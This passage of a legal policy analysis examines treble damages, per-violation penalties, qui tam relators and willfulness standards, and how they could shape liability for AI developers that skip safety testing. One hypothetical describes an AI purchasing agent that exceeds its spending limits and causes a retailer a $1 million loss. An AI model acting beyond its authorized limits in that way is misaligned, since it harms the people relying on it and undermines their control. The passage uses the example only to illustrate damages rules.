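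The Eleventh Circuit set that ruling aside on September 1, 2026. It held that an officer must occupy a continuing position, and a relator's role ends with her case. She receives no salary, only a share of the money if she wins, and someone else can rarely take her place. The Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits had already rejected similar challenges, as Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes.

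But the Eleventh Circuit left two further arguments against the constitutionality of relator suits for the trial court to consider, according to Goodwin's *Eleventh Circuit’s Zafirov Decision Leaves Key Constitutional Questions Open* (2026). One is that the president has too little control over relators to ensure that the law is faithfully executed. The other is that only the executive branch may bring enforcement suits on behalf of the United States. Challenges are also pending in the Fifth Circuit and in the Third Circuit, where Janssen has appealed. Goodwin writes that Supreme Court justices Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett have shown interest in the question.

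A Fifth Circuit case from November 2026 gives relators' defenders an example of government control. Brook Jackson had sued over the integrity of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government first declined to join her suit, but later returned and asked the judge to dismiss it over her objection, partly because it conflicted with public health policy. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in an opinion by Judge Willett. If the government can end a suit it dislikes, the relator looks less like an independent prosecutor. Opponents can reply that the government must first notice the problem and persuade a judge.

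Relators could be valuable under an AI statute because a near miss may have no victims who can sue. An engineer who knows that her company skipped a safety test might be the only person able to prove it, and a share of the penalties would give her a reason to come forward. The current challenge to relators concerns federal executive power, so a state could probably still authorize them under its own law if the Supreme Court struck down the federal provision. Congress could also protect a federal AI statute by letting the government and injured people sue under separate provisions that would remain in force without the relator provision.

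### What would count as one AI violation?

The False Claims Act already applies to some AI companies. If a developer falsely told a federal agency that it had tested a model for dangerous behavior, and the test mattered to the agency's decision to pay, each bill for the model could be a false claim. A developer that billed monthly would face 12 penalties in a year, and one that billed daily would face 365. If the model had worked well, the agency might struggle to prove any loss, but the developer would still owe the penalties. Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit, CVS Take Aim at Big False Claims Act Judgments* (2025) describes CVS's challenge to a $165 million penalty imposed even though the jury found no damages.

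A statute aimed directly at unsafe AI would need its own definition of a single violation. Suppose it requires a safety test before release and sets a penalty of $10,000 per violation. A developer skips the test and offers the model for 30 days. One million people use it and receive 200 million answers.

| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Total penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| each release | 1 | $10,000 |
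| each day of operation | 30 | $300,000 |
| each user | 1 million | $10 billion |
| each answer | 200 million | $2 trillion |

A large developer would hardly notice the first two penalties. The last would bankrupt almost any company, and a court would probably reduce it as an excessive fine. The judge would then choose the amount with little guidance from the legislature, creating the uncertainty a fixed penalty was supposed to avoid.

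Counting users or answers would also penalize a model more for being popular than for being dangerous. A model that gives cooking advice to a million people may pose much less risk than one that helps a few hundred people design viruses. Counting users makes sense for some violations, such as exposing private data, because each additional user is another victim, but it is a poor measure of the risk that a model will help cause a catastrophe.

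*Bornstein* suggests that a better starting point is to count the developer's own acts. The statute could treat each required test that the developer skipped, and each false statement it made to a regulator, as one violation. It could add a penalty for each day that the model remained available after the developer learned of the problem, to give the developer a reason to withdraw it quickly. With so few violations, the penalty for each would have to be far larger than $10,000 to affect a company worth billions.

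This choice is especially important for autonomous systems, because one faulty update could cause a thousand copies of a developer's model to break into a thousand companies' computers. A statute that also trebled damages could count the update as a single violation and still impose substantial liability, because each company could sue for three times its own loss.

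## When should the multiple depend on the defendant's state of mind?

An antitrust defendant owes treble damages regardless of what it knew or intended, whereas most states reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Trademark, patent and consumer statutes offer several rules between these extremes. Making an AI multiplier depend on state of mind would spare a developer that made an honest mistake, but it could also spare one that deliberately avoided learning what its model could do.

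### Ordinary infringers and counterfeiters

A business can sue under federal trademark law when a competitor's name or logo is likely to confuse buyers. Section 1117(a) lets it recover its own damages and the infringer's profits. The judge may award up to three times the proven damages, and may raise or lower an award of profits that seems inadequate or excessive, but the adjusted sum must be "compensation and not a penalty." A judge can therefore add money because lost sales are hard to prove, but not simply because the infringer behaved badly.

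Section 1117(b) has a harsher rule for anyone who intentionally uses a mark knowing that it is counterfeit. The judge must treble the damages or the profits, whichever is greater, and add a reasonable attorney's fee, unless there are extenuating circumstances. Congress wrote this rule in 1984, after some judges declined to treble damages even in egregious cases. In a joint statement reprinted in the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1712*, the bill's sponsors explained that the "not a penalty" sentence does not apply to counterfeiting because trebling is partly meant to punish it. Their example of extenuating circumstances was a small, unsophisticated seller who could no longer support a family after paying treble damages.

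Suppose a handbag maker loses $200,000 in sales to a seller who makes a $500,000 profit. If the seller is an ordinary infringer, the judge can raise the damages to at most $600,000. If the seller knew the bags were counterfeit, the judge must normally treble the profit and award $1.5 million.

State of mind also matters when a judge decides whether to award profits at all. In *Romag Fasteners v. Fossil* (2020), factories making handbags for Fossil had used counterfeit Romag fasteners. A jury found that Fossil had shown "callous disregard" for Romag's rights but had not acted willfully, so the trial judge refused to award any profits. The Supreme Court held that willfulness was not required, because Congress had written that requirement into the statute for a different trademark violation but not for this one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the defendant's state of mind was still a highly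 important consideration.

The Court limited awards of profits in another way in *Dewberry Group v. Dewberry Engineers* (2025). A judge had awarded nearly $43 million against a property company that reported no profits because its affiliates owned the buildings and collected the rent. The Court held that "defendant's profits" means only the profits of the company that was sued. It left open whether a judge could raise an inadequate award to reflect money that the defendant had really earned through others. Profits would be a poor base for an AI multiplier for a similar reason, since a developer that is still losing money has no profits to multiply.

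### What a patent infringer must have known

A company that infringes a patent it has never heard of still owes ordinary damages. Under section 284 of the Patent Act, the judge "may increase the damages up to three times." Congress set no condition on the increase, but courts have long required willful infringement.

Courts have changed their minds about what counts as willful patent infringement. In 1983 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that a company that knew of a patent had a duty to get legal advice before risking infringement. In *In re Seagate* (2007) it replaced that duty with a much stricter test for patent owners. The owner had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that there was an objectively high likelihood of infringing a valid patent, and that the company knew of this risk or the risk was obvious. If the company's lawyers raised a reasonable defense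 at trial, the owner failed the first part, even if nobody at the company had thought of that defense when it started selling the product.

Zimmer, a maker of surgical equipment, benefited from this rule. According to testimony, it had all but told its designers to copy its rival Stryker's device for cleaning tissue during surgery. A jury awarded Stryker $70 million for willful infringement. The trial judge added $6.1 million and trebled the total to more than $228 million. The Federal Circuit canceled the trebling because Zimmer's lawyers had presented reasonable defenses.

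The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the *Seagate* test in *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016), decided together with Stryker's case. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that culpability depends on what a person knew when he acted, so a deliberate copier should not escape increased damages because of "his attorney's ingenuity." The Court also lowered the burden of proof to a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) and told the Federal Circuit to defer to trial judges. Roberts still reserved increased damages for "egregious cases," and even then a judge may decline to award them.

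Justice Stephen Breyer added in a concurrence that knowing about a patent is not enough by itself to justify multiplied damages. He worried about companies that send thousands of letters demanding payment for doubtful patents. A small business that receives such a letter may have to spend up to $100,000 on a legal opinion or pay for a license it does not need. Congress had already provided that a company's failure to get legal advice cannot be used to prove willfulness.

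Once a jury or judge has found willful infringement, the judge decides whether to increase the damages and by how much. Most judges use nine factors from *Read v. Portec* (1992). They consider whether the infringer copied deliberately, wanted to harm the patent owner, tried to conceal the infringement, and investigated the patent and formed an honest belief that it was invalid or not infringed. They also consider the infringer's size and finances, its behavior in the lawsuit, how long the infringement lasted, whether the infringer did anything to remedy it, and how close the case was.

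### How often judges increase patent damages

*An Empirical Study* (Sandrik 2021) found 110 rulings between 2010 and 2020 in which a trial judge decided whether to increase damages for willful infringement. Judges increased them in 70 rulings (64 percent) but trebled them in only 16. *Enhanced Patent Damages* (Velez, Ferri and Lehrman 2023) counted 73 rulings after *Halo*. Judges increased damages in 40 of those, by an average factor of 2.2, and trebled them in 40 percent of the cases.

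The legal test affects how often courts find willfulness and increase damages. *Enhanced Damages, Litigation Cost Recovery, and Interest* (Chien and colleagues, 2019) reports that the share of final judgments finding willful infringement fell from 48 to 37 percent after *Seagate*. The share of willful cases in which judges increased damages fell from over 80 percent to 55 percent. Sandrik found that *Halo* had the opposite effect, raising findings of willfulness from 37 to 65 percent of decisions. IPWatchdog's *Piercing Halo’s Haze at Year Five* (2021) reported six to eight judgments a year with increased damages from 2014 to 2016, and 13 to 15 a year from 2017 to 2020.

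Sandrik also recorded how judges ruled when they mentioned particular factors:

| What the judge found | Number of rulings | Share with increased damages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motive to harm the patent owner | 20 | 100% |
| Deliberate copying | 56 | 87.5% |
| Legitimate defense | 25 | 12% |
| Good faith | 6 | 0% |

The factors are less predictable than these figures suggest. A judge who has decided to punish a company will probably describe its motives harshly, and one who has decided to spare it has reason to emphasize its good faith. Location seems to matter too. Velez and colleagues found that judges increased damages in 9 percent of rulings in Delaware and 86 percent in the Central District of California, though each court had few cases.

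The studies also leave out most disputes. Patent owners filed about 4,600 complaints in 2017, a year with only 122 trials, and many defendants may have settled for more because they feared a multiplier.

### Five state consumer laws

States have tried a wider range of rules in their consumer protection laws:

| State | What allows or requires a multiple | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North Carolina | any violation that causes a loss | 3, automatically |
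| New Jersey | any violation that causes a measurable loss | 3, automatically |
| Massachusetts | a willful or knowing violation, or a bad-faith refusal to settle | at least 2, at most 3 |
| Texas | a knowing or intentional violation | up to 3, on a larger base if intentional |
| Washington | the judge's discretion | up to 3, with increased damages capped at $25,000 |

North Carolina's highest court held in *Marshall v. Miller* (1981) that a company's good faith is no defense. The company's state of mind matters mainly for the attorney's fee, which a successful consumer can recover only if the company acted willfully and unjustifiably refused to resolve the dispute.

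New Jersey considers state of mind earlier, when deciding whether there was a violation. A seller who makes a false statement can owe treble damages even if he believed it, but one who leaves out an important fact is generally liable only if he did so knowingly. Under a similar AI statute, a developer that falsely called its model safe would be liable even if it believed the claim. A developer that made no claim about safety would be better off not knowing about dangers it might otherwise have to disclose.

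Texas distinguishes between acting knowingly, which means with actual awareness of the deception or unfairness, and acting intentionally, which also requires a specific intent that the consumer rely on it. Suppose a builder's false statement costs a family $10,000 and causes distress that a jury values at $5,000. If the builder acted knowingly, the family can recover for the distress, but the jury can multiply only the $10,000. If he acted intentionally, the jury can multiply the full $15,000. The punishment can therefore rise with guilt without a separate multiple for each mental state, but the jury has to decide whether the builder only knew he was deceiving the family or also intended them to rely on the deception.

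Washington's cap prevents a small dispute from becoming very expensive, but it would make the multiplier almost irrelevant to an AI developer that had caused a $10 million loss.

### Letters and settlement offers

At least 30 days before suing, a Massachusetts consumer must normally send the company a written demand that describes what the company did and how it hurt the consumer. If the company makes a reasonable written offer within 30 days and the consumer rejects it, the court can limit the award to the amount of that offer. If the company refuses the demand in bad faith, knowing or having reason to know that it broke the law, the court must at least double the damages, even if the original violation was innocent.

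If a consumer lost $10,000, a prompt offer of $10,000 could therefore cap the company's liability at that amount, but a company that refused in bad faith would owe $20,000 to $30,000. Much larger sums were at stake in *Rhodes v. AIG Domestic Claims* (2012), where an insurer delayed a fair offer to a woman left paraplegic by a truck accident. The state's highest court doubled her whole judgment against the people responsible for the accident, about $11.3 million, so the insurer owed about $22 million.

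Texas requires 60 days' notice and limits the consumer's recovery if the company made an adequate offer. These rules encourage quick payment, and they make state of mind easier to prove because the company has received a dated letter describing the problem. An AI statute could use letters the same way. Once an outside researcher had reported a specific danger to a developer, the developer could no longer claim ignorance if it left the model unchanged. Breyer's worry about mass letters would apply here too, so the statute should require each letter to include enough detail for the developer to reproduce the problem.

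A settlement offer should not remove the multiplier in near-miss cases. In Weil's clinical trial example, a company that escaped the multiplier by promptly offering the participants their $10 million would pay nothing for the $2 billion risk it had also created. A quick offer is good evidence that a company treats its customers fairly, but little evidence of whether it was careful before the accident.

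### Does the condition reward ignorance?

Because a patent owner usually has to prove that the infringer knew about the patent, lawyers have long advised engineers not to read patents. The National Research Council reported this practice in 2004. Sandrik calls the evidence for it perhaps largely anecdotal, but several academics and an industry association have also described it. This advice defeats a main purpose of patents, which is to let others learn from an invention.

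She argues that the advice also hurts the companies. Courts don't increase damages merely because somebody read a patent, and reading it can help a company avoid infringement or show good faith. In one drug case, managers had given chemists a patent and told them to look for areas it did not cover. The judge treated this as a sign of good faith. Another judge declined to increase damages against a company that had relied on two legal opinions totaling 70 pages.

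Her argument is persuasive for a company that can afford careful legal work, but it rests partly on six rulings that found good faith. She also acknowledges that ignorance has a practical advantage. Judges now routinely dismiss claims of willful infringement at the start of a case if the patent owner cannot point to facts suggesting that the company knew of the patent, and a company that has never looked for patents leaves less evidence of such knowledge.

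### Why AI developers might avoid looking for danger

A developer's ignorance about its AI model would be more harmful than a company's ignorance about patents. Patents are public, so others can read them even if one company's engineers refuse to. Information about what a new model might do is often available only to its developer. Ramakrishnan points out that outside evaluators depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for access, and that some of the worst risks are still poorly understood.

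Ramakrishnan argues that companies already have a commercial reason not to look for dangers, because finding one may bring bad publicity, and that liability gives them two more. A test result can help a plaintiff prove that the model caused an injury. It can also show that the company knew about the danger, which exposes the company to punitive damages. He accepts that a record of careful testing can help a company show that it took reasonable care, so liability can also encourage testing. But he thinks the incentive to avoid testing is stronger in AI than in drugs, chemicals or cars, because those industries have regulators who can demand tests and disclosures, and AI has no comparable regulator.

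Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious fault, and a $1 million test would reveal it. If the developer does not find the fault, it has a 50 percent chance of causing $100 million in losses. A $5 million repair would reduce that chance to 20 percent. Testing is worthwhile for society, because it lowers the total expected cost from $5 million to $3.5 million. Assume that the developer will release the model either way, can pay any award, and owes at least compensatory damages for any harm. Its own expected costs depend on when a court trebles the damages:

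| When the court trebles damages | Skip the test | Test and repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | $5 million | $3.5 million |
| Only if the developer knew of the fault | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| Always | $15 million | $7.5 million |
| Only if the developer skipped the test or ignored the result | $15 million | $3.5 million |

Under the second rule, the developer saves money by remaining ignorant. It would test if courts followed Breyer's view that knowledge alone does not justify a multiplier, because it repaired what it could and so would not face one. But developers might not rely on Breyer's view until a court had ruled on the question.

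Automatic trebling gives a developer a reason to test its model, but it punishes a developer that has tested and fixed the problems it found. It also strengthens the incentive to avoid evidence of causation, because the developer escapes larger damages when victims cannot prove causation. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model on their own computers. If a criminal then uses the model in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model he used. A developer that had kept the model on its own servers could have logged his activity.

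### Treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge

One reply is that courts can treat willful blindness as knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a company is willfully blind if it believes a fact is very likely true and deliberately avoids confirming it.

A Texas federal court applied this idea to a policy against reading patents in *Motiva Patents v. Sony* (2019). Motiva alleged that another defendant, HTC, had told its employees not to review other people's patents. The judge let the willful infringement claim continue, although Motiva had not adequately alleged that HTC knew of Motiva's patents before the suit. The ruling came early in the case and assumed the allegations were true, and some other courts have been more forgiving of such policies.

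A willful blindness standard would cover an AI developer whose managers canceled a test because they feared the result, but not one that never suspected a problem because nobody there had thought about it. The False Claims Act's standard, which includes reckless disregard of the truth, would cover some developers of the second kind. Either standard would require a plaintiff to prove what people inside the company were thinking, and managers can learn not to write down their reasons.

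### Making the missing test the trigger

A legislature could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring developers to investigate. Ramakrishnan suggests that lawmakers consider extra damages when a developer injures someone and either did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident or did not hire competent, independent experts to look for that kind of risk. He also suggests penalties or extra damages after a catastrophe if the developer had not used a specific safety precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm.

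These triggers depend mainly on what the developer did, which is easier to establish than what it knew. They also reverse the incentive in the patent cases, because a company with no record of an investigation would face a greater risk of multiplied damages than one with an extensive record. Under these triggers, the developer would save $11.5 million in expected costs by testing and making the repair (last row of the table).

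The result depends on the quality of the test. A list of tests written into a statute would soon be out of date, and a developer could satisfy a vague duty with a test so easy that any model would pass. Independent evaluators would help if they had full access and the developer could not replace them after a bad report. The trigger would also need to cover developers that ran a good test and ignored the result. That would bring back some argument about who knew what, but the argument would concern a written report and the decision that followed it.

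Ramakrishnan doubts that changing liability rules can fully overcome the incentive to avoid finding risks, and he wants the law to require investigation before anyone is hurt. The extra damages he proposes would apply only after an injured person had won a lawsuit, so a developer that skipped every test but happened to hurt no one would owe nothing unless the statute also set a civil penalty for each skipped test.

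## Are multiplied damages compensation or punishment, and what turns on the answer?

The part of a treble damages award that exceeds the plaintiff's loss looks like punishment, especially when the law reserves it for people who knew they were doing wrong. But it can also compensate for losses that courts leave out of the proven amount, such as years of lost interest. American courts have described multiplied damages both ways. Which description a court uses can determine whether a county must pay, whether an injured patient owes tax on her award, and how much she collects if the defendant goes bankrupt.

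### What the Supreme Court has said

In the 1977 bowling case, Marshall called the Clayton Act's treble damages clause "in essence a remedial provision" because only people injured by the violation can collect, and the award is a multiple of the injury they prove. He accepted that trebling also punishes and deters. Treating the clause as mainly a remedy helped the defendant, because it supported limiting recovery to the kind of harm the antitrust laws were meant to prevent, and the rival bowling centers had suffered no such harm.

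The Supreme Court's *Texas Industries, Inc. v. Radcliff Materials, Inc.* (1981) stressed the other purpose, punishment and deterrence, as a reason to refuse contribution, which this time hurt the defendant. The two opinions are compatible, since a clause can have two purposes, but each relied on the purpose that supported its result. Lawyers on either side of a later case can therefore quote an opinion on the same clause in their favor.

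In *Vermont Agency v. Stevens*, a former lawyer for Vermont's environmental agency sued it under the False Claims Act, accusing it of exaggerating the hours its staff had worked on federal grants. The Supreme Court (2000) held that a private relator cannot use the Act to sue a state. The Act applies to any "person," and courts presume that this word does not include states. Justice Antonin Scalia found further support in the presumption that governments do not owe punitive damages, because he considered the Act's damages "essentially punitive in nature."

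The Court had suggested in *Bornstein* that the Act's older remedy of double damages and a $2,000 penalty was not punitive. Scalia distinguished the newer version because it provided for treble damages and penalties of up to $10,000. He also cited a 1943 decision that had drawn a similar line between double and treble damages, but he did not explain why the line should fall there.

Three years later, Cook County, Illinois, tried to use this reasoning to escape the Act. The county's hospital had received a $5 million federal grant to study a treatment for pregnant drug addicts. Janet Chandler, who ran the study until she was fired, claimed that the county and a research institute had broken the rules on human subjects and reported "ghost" participants. The county argued that Congress must have exempted local governments in 1986, when it replaced double damages with punitive treble damages.

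The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Cook County, Illinois v. United States ex rel. Chandler* (2003). Local governments had counted as "persons" since 1863, and Justice David Souter thought it implausible that Congress had silently exempted them in a law meant to strengthen the Act. He added that treble damages "have a compensatory side." The government may have to give a relator up to 30 percent of the award, and the Act does not separately provide for prejudgment interest or for consequential damages, which cover further losses caused by a fraud. In 1986 the Senate had proposed treble damages and the House double damages, both with consequential damages added. Congress adopted treble damages without consequential damages.

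Suppose a false claim costs the government $1 million, and a relator wins the case eight years later. The interest rate and investigation costs below are invented.

| Where the treble damages go | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Relator's share, at 30 percent | $900,000 |
| Original loss | $1,000,000 |
| Eight years of simple interest at 5 percent | $400,000 |
| Investigation and disruption | $200,000 |
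| Left over | $500,000 |
| Total | $3,000,000 |

Only $500,000 of the $3 million exceeds what the government needed to break even. It would still be a stretch to call the other $2.5 million all compensation, because it includes the relator's $900,000 reward for bringing the case and the defendant pays three times what it took. The same payment can be both compensation for the recipient and punishment for the defendant.

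A month later, the Supreme Court brought these decisions together in *PacifiCare Health Systems, Inc. v. Book* (2003), a dispute over RICO. Doctors claimed that health insurers had failed to pay them for treating patients. Their contracts required arbitration but barred the arbitrators from awarding punitive damages. Scalia described a "spectrum between purely compensatory and strictly punitive awards," with different treble damages statutes at different points. He cited the False Claims Act as an example near the punitive end and the Clayton Act as mainly remedial. Earlier decisions had also called RICO's treble damages remedial.

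### What moves a statute along the spectrum

The Court has never set out a test. Souter wrote that the point where repayment becomes punishment "defies general formulation" and depends partly on the course of each case. The opinions, together with the patent and trademark law in the previous section, suggest that several features matter:

| Feature | Closer to compensation | Closer to punishment |
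| --- | --- | --- |
| Who collects | only people who suffered a loss | people who lost nothing |
| How the amount is set | a limited multiple of a proven loss | an open-ended sum chosen by a jury |
| Interest and further losses | the multiplier replaces them | the statute pays them separately |
| Penalties | none | a sum for each violation as well |
| Trigger | any violation | knowledge, recklessness or malice |

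By these measures, the antitrust and False Claims Act remedies are more alike than the Court's descriptions suggest. Both statutes treble damages, and plaintiffs under both usually receive no prejudgment interest. The most convincing difference is that the False Claims Act requires knowledge or recklessness, whereas a company can owe treble antitrust damages after an honest mistake about the law. In *Vermont Agency*, however, Scalia relied on the size of the damages and penalties.

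### Counties, contracts and caps

Ordinarily, a local government owes punitive damages only if a statute expressly says so. *Chandler* made counties liable under the False Claims Act anyway, but some courts have applied the rule to RICO. In *Genty v. Resolution Trust Corp.* (1991), the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and New Jersey held that a township could not be liable under RICO because treble damages were mainly punitive. If an AI statute did not mention public bodies, a county hospital whose dosing software had injured patients could make the same argument.

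Arbitration clauses create a similar uncertainty for private plaintiffs. The trial judge in *PacifiCare* had let the doctors bring their RICO claims in court because he thought their contracts' ban on punitive damages would deprive them of treble damages in arbitration. The Supreme Court sent the claims to arbitration, where an arbitrator would first have to decide what "punitive" meant. An AI developer could put the same ban in its terms of service. A business customer claiming treble damages might then spend months arguing about whether the ban covers them before reaching the facts. The legislature could prevent this by stating that a ban on punitive damages does not cover the multiplier.

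The label can also matter if a plaintiff dies. Under an old common law rule, a claim for a penalty died with the person who held it, but a claim for compensation could pass to the estate. In *United States v. NEC Corp.* (1993), the Eleventh Circuit classed the False Claims Act as remedial and allowed a relator's suit to continue after his death. Seven years later, the Supreme Court called the Act's damages essentially punitive. State laws vary. If a state lets estates recover compensation but not punitive damages, a patient's death before judgment could reduce a trebled award from $3 million to $1 million.

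Courts are reluctant to apply new damages rules to old conduct, whether the damages are compensatory or punitive. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), a harassed employee's appeal was pending when Congress authorized both kinds of damages for workplace discrimination. The Supreme Court refused to apply either kind to earlier conduct because Congress had not clearly told it to. But the Court suggested that retroactive punitive damages would raise serious constitutional doubts even if Congress had been clear.

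AI makes the timing harder, because a developer might release a model a year before a statute takes effect and the accident might happen a year after. If the violation is releasing the model untested, it is over before the statute takes effect. A legislature that wants to reach older models should therefore define the violation to include continuing to offer an untested model, since the developer can still comply by withdrawing it.

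State caps on punitive damages could also reduce a multiplied award. Many states limit punitive damages to a fixed sum, a multiple of compensatory damages, or a combination of the two, as the Supreme Court noted in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008). Virginia's cap is $350,000. If a Virginia AI statute trebled a $10 million loss and a court treated the extra $20 million as punitive damages subject to the cap, the total would fall from $30 million to $10.35 million. A court would have good reason to apply the more specific AI statute over the cap, but the legislature could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that excludes the multiplier from the cap.

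### Tax

In *Commissioner v. Glenshaw Glass* (1955), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs owe income tax on the punitive two-thirds of treble antitrust damages. According to Mondaq's *Historic Tax Case Commissioner v Glenshaw Glass Co*, one plaintiff, Goldman, had lost $125,000 in profits and won $375,000. Goldman reported $125,000 as income but argued that the other $250,000 was punitive and therefore not taxable.

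Goldman would have gained nothing by calling the extra money compensation, because compensation for lost profits is taxable too. The label matters much more to people with physical injuries, because federal tax law exempts compensation for a physical injury but not punitive damages. If a court trebles a patient's $1 million award and the extra $2 million counts as punitive, she would owe $700,000 in tax at a rate of 35 percent. A state legislature can describe the money as compensation, but federal courts will decide whether the exemption applies.

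A defendant company can usually deduct damages paid to private plaintiffs as a business expense, even if they are punitive. Under section 162(g) of the tax code, however, it can deduct only one-third of the treble damages it pays for an antitrust violation if it has been convicted of that violation or has pleaded guilty or no contest.

At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, deducting a $300 million award saves a profitable company $63 million. After a conviction, the deduction saves only $21 million. This limit does not cover treble damages under other laws, so the public would in effect pay about a fifth of a private AI award unless Congress extended it. The rules are stricter for payments to a government, which a company generally cannot deduct unless they are identified as restitution or as the cost of coming into compliance with the law.

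### Bankruptcy

In *Cohen v. de la Cruz* (1998), a landlord in Hoboken, New Jersey, had charged his tenants $31,382.50 more than the city's rent control law allowed. When the city ordered him to repay it, he filed for bankruptcy. The bankruptcy judge found that he had committed fraud and trebled the damages to $94,147.50 under the state consumer law.

Bankruptcy normally cancels a person's unpaid debts, but not debts for money obtained by fraud. A landlord who owed his tenants triple damages for fraudulently overcharging them argued that this exception covered only the original overcharge, because that was all he had obtained. The Supreme Court unanimously held that he still owed the whole award, including the tenants' attorney's fees, because all of it resulted from the fraud. It did not matter whether the extra two-thirds of the damages was compensation or punishment.

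This decision does little for the victims of a failed AI company. The fraud rule mainly concerns individuals, who may earn money again after bankruptcy. A company that liquidates has only its remaining assets, so the order in which creditors are paid matters more. In an ordinary liquidation under chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, claims for multiple or punitive damages are paid after the claims of ordinary unsecured creditors, except to the extent that they compensate for an "actual pecuniary loss."

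Suppose a developer has $50 million left after paying its secured and priority debts. It owes suppliers $40 million. It also owes injured patients $60 million, because a statute trebled their $20 million in medical bills and lost wages.

| How the law ranks the extra $40 million | Suppliers receive | Patients receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After ordinary debts | $33.3 million | $16.7 million |
| Equally with ordinary debts | $20 million | $30 million |

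Under the actual rule (the first row), the patients receive nothing from the multiplier and do not even recover their full losses. There is a good reason for this, since the suppliers did nothing wrong and would otherwise be paying for the developer's punishment. But a multiplier therefore adds least for victims when the developer cannot pay, which is the situation that most worries writers on AI liability. A state could not change the order of payment by calling the extra money compensation, because bankruptcy law is federal and the order depends on whether the money covers an actual loss.

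### Collecting in Britain

Parliament passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 because British governments disliked American antitrust suits against British companies. Section 5 bars courts in the United Kingdom from enforcing a foreign judgment that doubles, trebles or otherwise multiplies a sum assessed as compensation. The ban covers any sum payable under such a judgment, so the plaintiff may lose the original damages as well as the added amount.

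Suppose American patients win $30 million, trebled from $10 million, against a London developer with no assets in the United States. They could collect nothing, although an untrebled judgment for $10 million might have been enforceable. If the developer did have American assets and paid the $30 million, section 6 might let it sue the patients in Britain to recover the extra $20 million. That right has exceptions, including one for companies whose principal place of business is in the country where the judgment was given.

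The British rule applies to any multiplied award, even one that every American court would call compensatory, but its wording does not cover a separate punitive sum chosen by a jury. Patients might do better to obtain a separate award of single damages on an ordinary negligence claim, because in *Lewis v Eliades* (2003) the English Court of Appeal allowed enforcement of the unmultiplied awards in an American judgment that also included trebled RICO damages.

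### Collecting twice for the same conduct

Plaintiffs often sue under several laws at once, and more than one may provide for extra damages. Kelco, the small Vermont waste company, sued its larger competitor under federal antitrust law and Vermont tort law. Its actual damages were trebled on the antitrust claim, and the punitive award on the tort claim was 117 times its actual damages, according to one of the opinions in the Supreme Court's *BFI, Inc. v. Kelco Disposal, Inc.* The trial judge let Kelco take either $153,438 plus attorney's fees under antitrust law or about $6 million under state law, but not both.

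Election of remedies requires a plaintiff to choose one of two overlapping awards. Courts have long used it to stop plaintiffs from collecting twice for one loss. It is harder to apply to extra damages, because they don't compensate for a loss and the legislature may have wanted both punishments.

North Carolina and Texas have settled the question by statute. A North Carolina plaintiff must choose before judgment between punitive damages and multiplied damages under another law. In Texas, a plaintiff who chooses a multiplied award cannot also receive exemplary damages, the state's term for punitive damages. Both states also cap punitive damages, so the choice may involve less money than it seems to. For a purely financial loss of $1 million, North Carolina caps punitive damages at $3 million, so a plaintiff could receive up to $4 million in total, compared with $3 million from trebling. Texas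 usually caps them at $2 million, so the maximum total is $3 million, the same as with treble damages. In both states, punitive damages also require much stronger proof.

RICO has no such clause. In *Neibel v. Trans World Assurance* (1997), the Ninth Circuit allowed plaintiffs to collect both RICO treble damages and state punitive damages for the same conduct. This has some merit, since punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved and RICO's multiplier does not. But jurors generally choose the punitive award without knowing that the judge will also treble the compensation. If they think $4 million is the right punishment, the defendant will pay more than they intended.

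In a hypothetical AI case, a retailer loses $1 million because a developer's AI purchasing agent exceeds its spending limits. The jury awards $4 million in punitive damages under state tort law, and no cap applies. An AI statute trebles the loss and adds a $300,000 attorney's fee.

| Rule | Calculation | Retailer receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No election | $1 million + $2 million + $4 million + fee | $7.3 million |
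| Election, retailer chooses the multiplier | 3 × $1 million + fee | $3.3 million |
| Election, retailer chooses punitive damages | $1 million + $4 million | $5 million |
| Multiplier credited against punitive damages | $1 million + $2 million + $2 million + fee | $5.3 million |

The retailer recovers its original $1 million only once under every rule. If it has to choose, it will probably take the $5 million. But an appeals court might then cut the punitive award to $1 million, leaving the retailer with $2 million unless it can change its choice. Under the rule in the last row, the developer pays the multiplier and then only as much of the punitive award as exceeds it, so the retailer would still have $3.3 million after that cut. This seems the best rule for an AI statute, because it keeps the multiplier as a reliable minimum without punishing the developer more than the jury intended.

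A credit of this kind does not help if different plaintiffs collect for the same loss. In *California v. ARC America* (1989), four states that had bought products containing cement through intermediaries claimed that the cement makers had fixed prices. *Illinois Brick* barred them, as indirect buyers, from recovering damages under federal law. The Supreme Court held that they could still recover under state laws that gave indirect buyers a claim, even though the cement makers might also owe federal treble damages to the direct buyers.

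In the adhesive example, a state law that gave the hotels treble damages would therefore raise the manufacturers' total bill back to $10.5 million. Congress could prevent this in an AI statute by overriding state multipliers or by requiring courts to subtract what the developer already paid for the same loss. If it does neither, courts will probably follow *ARC America* and let state awards add to federal ones.

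### Can the legislature simply choose the label?

A state legislature can settle questions that depend on its own law, such as whether its cap applies, whether the claim survives death, whether counties must pay, and whether the plaintiff must choose between remedies. It has much less control over federal tax and bankruptcy, and none over enforcement in Britain. Congress can also settle the tax and bankruptcy questions, but neither legislature can avoid a constitutional limit by changing a statute's wording.

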